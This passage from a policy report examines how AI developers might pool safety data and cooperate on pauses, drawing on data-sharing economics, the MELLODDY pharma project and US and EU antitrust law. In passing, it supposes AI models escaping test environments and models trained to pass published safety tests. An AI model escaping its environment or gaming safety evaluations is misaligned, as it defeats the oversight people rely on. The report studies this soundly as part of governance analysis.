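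When parties have different error targets, the most careful one ends up supplying the data. Suppose one party wants an error of 0.5, which takes 200 records, while the others are satisfied with an error of 1. In any stable arrangement, the careful party supplies all 200 records, because any other contributor could stop contributing and still have enough data for its own target. If a common standard required an error of 0.5 from everyone, no contributor to a pool of exactly 200 records could stop without missing the standard. A body that sets safety standards could therefore also make data sharing easier.

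### Which competitors will share

Data from another company may also be less relevant than a company's own. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) study parties that each estimate a different number, such as the success rate of an operation at their own hospital. Combining data reduces random error, but pulls each estimate towards the other parties' numbers. The table gives the expected errors in one of their examples, where all members of a group use the same model.

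| Records held by A, B and C | All separate | A and B together, C alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

In this example, parties with 5 records each all want to pool their data, while parties with 25 each prefer to work alone. For parties of equal size, the preference changes at 10 records each. Pools are therefore most useful for rare events, since no company has seen many of them. When two parties are small and one is large, the small ones pool their data and leave the large one out, because its data would dominate their model.

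If each party can customise its model by choosing how much weight to give every other party's data, Donahue and Kleinberg find that everyone does best in a single group. But the gains are uneven. When three parties have 30 records each and a fourth has 300, a customised pool reduces the small parties' error by 19 per cent and the large party's by about 2 per cent. The large party could then leave if taking part required even a little money or effort. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes how a pool can collapse after such a departure. The party with the most data leaves because it gains nothing, the next largest then has nobody worth learning from, and eventually no one shares.

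Competitors have a further reason to hold back. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, model two firms that use data to reduce their production costs. Suppose a firm has *n* records and its rival has *m*, and the part of the cost that data can remove is proportional to one over the number of records. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, sharing all their data increases the first firm's profit when

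(2 − γ)(1/*n* − 1/(*n* + *m*)) > γ(1/*m* − 1/*n*).

The number γ measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to nearly 1 for almost identical ones. The left-hand side reflects how much the firm saves by using the extra data, and the right-hand side reflects the advantage it gives up because its rival will have the same data. A firm with less data than its rival has no advantage to lose, so it always wants to share, but the firm with more data agrees only if its rival contributes enough.

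| Similarity of products (γ) | Share of the combined data the smaller firm must bring, if firms choose quantities | The same, if firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 43% |
| Nearly 1 | 41% | 50% |

Competition is fiercer when firms sell similar products and compete on price, and the leader then shares data only with a rival that is nearly its equal. Firms are somewhat more willing to share when the learning task is harder, because additional data stays useful for longer.

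Partial sharing allows deals that all-or-nothing sharing rules out. If one firm has 400 records, the other has 100, and γ = 0.5, the larger firm would refuse a full exchange. Tsoy and Konstantinov predict that the smaller firm would instead hand over all 100 of its records and receive about 12 in return.

Frontier models are close substitutes, so their developers are near the bottom of the table. Two equally strong developers might still agree to pool training data, but that would help both build more capable models sooner. Developers also expect a lead to bring more than lower costs, so a company racing for a decisive advantage would want much more in return for its data than a firm in this model.

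Safety data is different, because a company that helps a rival avoid an accident also spares itself the stricter rules that might follow.

### MELLODDY's shared model

MELLODDY ran from 2019 to 2022 with European public funding. The drug companies wanted to predict how a molecule would behave in laboratory tests, such as whether it would be toxic. Their records were trade secrets, and most of the molecules had no patent protection yet. According to *MELLODDY* (2022), the combined data covered more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules in more than 40,000 kinds of test.

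The model had two parts. All ten companies trained a common "trunk", which turned a molecule's structure into general features. Each company then trained a private "head", which used those features to predict the results of its own tests. The companies could therefore learn from one another without revealing which tests they ran.

All ten companies ended up with better models than they could train alone, but the gains were modest. Oldenhof and colleagues report a typical improvement of 4 per cent in sorting active molecules from inactive ones and 2 per cent in predicting the strength of an effect. Each percentage is the share of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect score that the shared model closed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' own sorting scores at 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, so a typical company's score might have risen from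 0.70 to about 0.71.

The range of molecules for which the model could make confident predictions grew by about 10 per cent. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a researcher who took part in early discussions of the project, notes that most of the new predictions were that a molecule would be inactive, which can still save a company from making and testing it. Gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, perhaps because companies run similar tests in these areas. More data kept improving the models, but with diminishing returns.

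Computing cost only about $1.2 million in the final year. Coordination was harder, because a mistake by one company could mean extra work for all the others, and at least three companies had to review every code change for security.

The project's benefits were also uneven, as Donahue and Kleinberg's model predicts. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former scientist at member company AstraZeneca, as saying, "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." Companies that contributed little gained more than those that contributed a lot. If the project had continued, the largest contributors would have had good reason to ask for payment or better access.

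In a newer network run by the company Apheris, only the companies that take part in a project receive the model it produces, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Five drug companies jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, on 20,167 confidential structures. Apheris reports in *Insights into the unknown* that, on 1,056 structures kept back for testing, the share of high-quality predictions rose from 35.6 per cent with the public version of the model to 52.1 per cent with the joint version. That increase includes what each company could have gained by training on its own data, but the joint model also beat every version trained on one company's data.

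Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* reports that four companies, three of them from the first group, began training a second model in September 2026. The three competitors' return for a second project is better evidence of commercial value than any test score.

### False and low-quality contributions

A rule that rewards contributions also gives parties a reason to fake them. Suppose each of the four parties must contribute at least 50 records. If one party invents its 50, it saves 0.5 in collection costs, and the pool holds 150 genuine records instead of 200. If the fakes do no other damage, the cheat's error rises from 0.5 to 0.67, but its total cost falls from 1 to 0.67. Audits can deter this. If a caught cheat has to leave the pool and work alone at a total cost of 2, cheating raises a party's expected cost once auditors catch more than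 one cheat in four.

MELLODDY's organisers thought deliberate sabotage was unlikely, because a company that corrupted its data could damage its own model more than anyone else's. This reasoning applies only to members that need the shared model. A frontier developer with a good private model might gain from degrading the shared model its competitors rely on.

The random numbers that hide each company's changes from the server also hide who sent useless or harmful ones, which makes such conduct harder to detect and good contributors harder to reward. A standard measure of a member's contribution, the Shapley value, averages how much that member's data adds to every possible group of other members. With ten companies, an exact calculation would require training a model for each of 1,023 groups. Most approximations require access to each member's data or individual changes.

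A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, lets a company show that it calculated its changes by the agreed method without revealing the data it used. Such a proof can expose a company that sends random numbers instead of training, but it can't establish that the underlying records are true. To guard against false records, someone has to inspect them or vet the company before it joins. The drug company Eli Lilly vets applicants to TuneLab, a platform that lets other companies use its models in return for training on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and about 50 had been accepted by April 2026 after interviews about the rigour of their science, according to Amsen.

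### What AI developers could pool

Federated learning would be difficult to apply to frontier models because every member must train the same model, or at least the same trunk, while rival developers use different designs and keep them secret. A smaller shared model would be more practical. For instance, developers could jointly train a filter that recognises attempts to get help with biological weapons. Each developer would train the filter on its own users' conversations, which privacy rules may prevent it from sharing, and add a private head to apply its own policies. The filter would improve safety without making any developer's main model more capable.

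Records of serious incidents are an even better candidate for pooling, because such incidents are rare. If one kind of escape from a test environment happens twice a year at each of five companies, each company has only two cases a year to study, but together they have ten. Developers need these records in some detail, so a shared dataset or an intermediary would work better than federated learning. The drug industry provides a modest precedent, since companies shared safety studies in eTRANSAFE but kept their raw discovery data to themselves in MELLODDY.

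For incident records, *c* in the formula above is mainly the expected harm from lawsuits and bad publicity. The number of records in the pool is proportional to 1/√*c*, so legal protection that cut *c* to a quarter of its current value would double the number of records. Removing company names would also help, although in such a small industry members could often guess which company a record came from.

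Misuse reports, such as the threat warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share, lose their value quickly. A warning that a criminal group is moving from one company's model to another's is much less useful a month later, so companies would need a fast channel more than a large archive. Free riding is also easier to punish than in a pool of training data, because members can stop sending warnings to a company that never sends any.

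Safety test results are comparable only if companies run the same tests in the same way. The companies in MELLODDY made their data comparable by preparing it with a common manual and software. AI developers could do the same, or pay for new tests together. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, now thinks drug companies might do better to generate new data jointly and publish it than to build more complex federated systems. Publication would be riskier for AI safety tests, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could copy the tricks that work. An intermediary could keep the tests private and report the scores.

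An intermediary could also check contributions in a way that a purely technical system can't. A developer could benefit from a false report, especially under a scheme such as Alaga and Schuett's, in which rivals pause on news of a dangerous capability. Embedded evaluators could check a report against the company's internal logs before anyone acted on it, and look for omitted incidents. The intermediary would also have to keep prices, release plans and similar information out of the shared data, because competition law limits what rivals can tell one another.

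## Competition law and the risk of a cartel

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is based on the idea that customers do best when rival companies decide separately what to make and when to sell it. Cooperation on safety often requires AI developers to make some of those decisions together. Such agreements may therefore be illegal, and they may benefit only the developers rather than the public.

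### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff first has to prove that an agreement exists. A developer that slows down on its own does not break Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same, because the Supreme Court requires more than similar behaviour to prove an agreement.

The restraint must also be unreasonable, which courts decide in one of two ways. Under the first, per se illegality, agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are unlawful whatever their justification. Two developers that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models would be illegally fixing prices, even if they did it to fund more safety research.

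Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also promotes competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can then answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a jury found that an unlawful slowdown had cost customers $500 million, the companies would owe $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine for developers that misreport how careful they are is $1 million per violation, so they risk far more by slowing down together.

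### From shared research to joint laboratories

Felstead expects most joint safety testing and incident sharing to survive a challenge under the rule of reason. The danger is that a developer testing a rival's unreleased model learns roughly what it can do and when it might go on sale. Companies that know each other's plans can compete less hard without ever agreeing to. An independent tester that passes on only the safety results would reduce this problem. Developers can divide research questions, but if one took business customers and the other took consumers to avoid duplicating safety work, they would be dividing the market, which is illegal per se.

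Established companies might also use common testing standards to exclude a competitor. In 1980 an American fire safety association voted on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit, who argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of these manufacturers. An AI standard could exclude rivals in the same way. For example, a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model after release would exclude every model with downloadable weights. Such a rule might have good safety reasons, so it matters who votes on it.

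Since 2004 Congress has given standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge their work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government owes actual rather than triple damages. To qualify, a body needs open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal. The protection covers only the body, not the companies that take part in it. The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might qualify if its founders shared control, but the founders would not be protected.

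Pooled research has the best legal protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as the 1984 law that helped SEMATECH, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and, if the members notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss. It covers experiments, tests of prototypes and exchanges of research findings, but not agreements that restrict how members sell their own products or unnecessary exchanges of information about prices and costs. A joint laboratory that tests models for dangerous capabilities would probably qualify, but a clause that delayed members' own releases would not. Members that merged their projects entirely would also be subject to the Clayton Act, which prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

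### Why a joint pause is the hardest case

An agreement to pause looks like a restriction of output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) assesses versions of the coordinated pausing scheme described earlier. Companies that each pause voluntarily under public pressure face little risk, because they have made no agreement. A contract to pause together could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

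The features that make a pause effective also help to prove that an agreement exists. A signed commitment shows that the companies agreed. When one company notifies the others of a failed test, it creates a record of rivals discussing what to develop. Verification shows that they checked on one another, and penalties show that they considered the agreement binding. Companies could leave out some of these features, but the agreement would be less stable. Without notices, for example, a plaintiff would have less evidence, but members would also take longer to discover cheating.

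Developers could try to avoid the per se rule by citing *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sport, limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits on output automatically, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless competing teams agree on rules. The NCAA still lost, since its plan raised prices and gave viewers fewer games. AI developers would struggle to use the same argument, because they already sell models without an agreement to pause. They could also argue that judges have no experience with safety pauses, which courts sometimes give as a reason for not condemning an agreement automatically.

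Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for customers, and judges could not exempt an industry because it considered competition dangerous in its own case. Developers could still argue that joint testing gives customers better information or more reliable models, since those benefits make competition work better. They would find it much harder to argue that they had to stop competing because the race itself was unsafe.

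Felstead thinks that a court might be more lenient with AI, since most potential victims of a catastrophe are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests safer wording, under which companies jointly invest in safety research but set their development schedules independently. This would protect them legally, but only because they would no longer be agreeing to slow down together.

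### The position in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its list of examples includes agreements to limit or control "technical development", which fits a slowdown in AI research fairly closely. But European law has no equivalent of the per se rule. Under Article 101(3), any agreement can in principle be lawful if it meets four conditions: it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains.

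In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers that sold nearly all of Europe's washing machines to stop making the least efficient ones. Customers would have less choice and some would pay more at first, but they would save on electricity. The Commission also counted the benefit to society of less pollution. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Their agreement had grown out of legitimate technical meetings. AI developers would have to show that a pause resembled the washing machine agreement more than the diesel one. The last of the four conditions would be especially difficult to meet if every leading developer joined.

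Joint research has a separate exemption in Europe, but competitors normally qualify only if their combined market share is 25 per cent or less, and they may not use the agreement to limit their output. In a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined several forms of AI cooperation under EU law, including the windfall clause and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to AGI. They found possible conflicts with competition law and suggested ways to reduce them through the design of the arrangements. Felstead raises a similar concern about OpenAI's promise under American law. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but helping the rival would require the rival's consent, which would create an agreement.

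Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that no European authority grants waivers of the kind that Amodei wants in the United States. Since 2004, European companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but its letters do not bind courts. A waiver from Washington would not protect American companies in Europe either.

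### Routes to legal protection

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. These letters suit cooperation that companies can describe precisely in advance. Reviews can be quick; during the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised answers within seven days for some projects. But a letter does not stop states or customers from suing.

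General guidelines would help more companies at once. From 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for collaborations they would normally not challenge. A research venture qualified if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. If there were six frontier developers, a laboratory run by three of them could qualify, but one run by four could not. A venture that included every developer would do the most to end the race between them, but it could never qualify.

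The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal, according to Felstead (2026) in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Under new leadership, the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and accepted comments until May. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked that the new guidelines cover safety testing and joint AI research. AI Central reported in July that the agencies had not issued any replacements. In November, antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance. Most of them opposed an antitrust exemption. One preferred guidance because the agencies can change it as the technology changes. The same expert warned that if the agencies start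 to weigh safety against competition, other industries will ask them to weigh other social goals too.

Only Congress can block private lawsuits, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a similar proposal by two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff. Their proposal would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. The proposal would protect companies that share warnings, but not companies that agree to slow down. Felstead suggests protecting a pause by amending the joint research law to allow limits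 on output that respond to a specific danger, end after a set time and are open to review.

The president may also be able to use the Defense Production Act to allow cooperation between developers. The Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives members a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The agreements require government supervision, so developers could not use them without a willing administration.

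A law requiring developers to pause would solve the antitrust problem most completely, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind developers that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace development. Companies may lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint requests to government.

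| Route | Who has to act | Could it cover a joint pause? | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research law as it stands | Companies, by notifying the government | No | Limits damages to the actual loss |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | If the department accepts it | None |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | If the agencies include it | None directly |
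| Exemption for sharing information | Congress | No | Blocks suits over the sharing |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Yes | Leaves no agreement to challenge |

### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. The two positions can be reconciled because Lehane was describing safety talks, which the rule of reason would probably allow, while Amodei also wanted companies to agree on limits to the pace of development.

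Ferguson responded on 15 September at Georgetown University, giving what he called his personal opinion. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In his view, the regulations would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". A month earlier he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that he worried more about monopolies in chips and power (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*). If he regards competition between the laboratories as a success, he has little reason to let them reduce it.

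The Trump adviser David Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they could slow down without anyone's permission, since their two companies set the frontier. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, which told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to change "so you can form a cartel". Sacks is right that each company may slow down alone, but he also said the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two to "agree not to build it", and such an agreement could violate Section 1. By October the administration was calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

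Four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products (*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and use no internal documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, and cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

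The plaintiffs' case is weak on whether the companies made an agreement. Executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything, and none of their statements set a limit on training. But the suit makes it riskier for companies to discuss a slowdown openly, since a company that asks whether an agreement would be legal may have the question used against it. The suit also shows that a friendly regulator would not be enough to protect companies, because the plaintiffs did not need anyone's approval to sue.

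### The case that safety cooperation protects incumbents

Developers who cooperate on safety could face the charge of forming a cartel even if their concern is sincere, since slowing down together could also raise their profits. Developers have to keep replacing their models because rivals' releases make the old ones hard to sell. If they all released a new model every eight months instead of every four, each would train half as many models a year, and customers would have no better product to switch to. Some developers also gain from their rivals' success. Google's parent company, for example, owns part of Anthropic.

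Safety rules can keep new competitors out because many of the costs are fixed and so weigh most on small companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* puts Anthropic's contract with its evaluator Accenture at $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 40 per cent for one that earns $500 million. A smaller developer would need fewer evaluators, but testing whether a model can help with biological weapons costs about as much for a small company as for a large one. The rules could burden open models most, because nobody can monitor or recall them after release.

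Members of a safety group may also get benefits that outsiders cannot buy. Project Glasswing, for example, gives its partners early access to a restricted model. The companies with the most expertise also tend to write the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his argument to pacing. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for cheaper copies. Aidan Gomez's complaint about the leading laboratories rests on the same argument.

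Outside evaluators may not solve this. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there. He notes that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and doubts that such monitoring works unless the government compels it.

History supports the suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt. If the accusation was true, cooperation in the name of public health delayed the technology it was supposed to produce.

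The objection is weaker against a slowdown that binds only the leaders, because smaller companies can then catch up. It is also weaker when the rules spare small companies the strictest duties, as California's law does. It is strongest against costly rules that bind everyone and that the leaders wrote themselves. Profit alone does not prove bad faith, since washing machine makers may also have earned more from efficient models. Even some critics see a place for cooperation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but still proposes a way to structure safety talks.

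### Telling safety cooperation from collusion

Since motives are hard to observe, courts and regulators have to look at how an agreement works.

| Feature | Points to safety | Points to a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a pause | A failed test with a published pass mark | A decision by the members |
| What stops | Work on the dangerous capability | New products in general |
| When it ends | On a fixed date or at a safety threshold | When the members choose |
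| Who sees confidential data | Independent evaluators | Rivals' commercial staff |
| Who can join | Any developer that meets the standard | Companies the founders approve |
| Who bears most of the cost | Developers of the most capable models | Small or new competitors |

The last feature is probably the hardest to fake, because a cartel would not choose a rule that burdens its own members the most. Members could not prove their good faith by agreeing to cap their prices during a pause, because the Supreme Court also treats agreed maximum prices as illegal per se. Each company could separately promise its own customers a price cap.

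Government supervision would help with most of the other features. Brookings suggests using the body that writes reliability standards for North America's power grid as a model. That body's rules bind American companies only after a federal agency approves them. An official who attends the meetings can also stop a discussion that turns to prices or release dates.

Penalties on outsiders can help a coalition grow, but they can also create a legal risk that careful design of the agreement doesn't remove. Competitors who jointly refuse to deal with another company are organising a boycott, which can break the Sherman Act. A coalition that needs to put pressure on outsiders would therefore do better to leave the penalties to a government, which can apply the same rule to members and outsiders.
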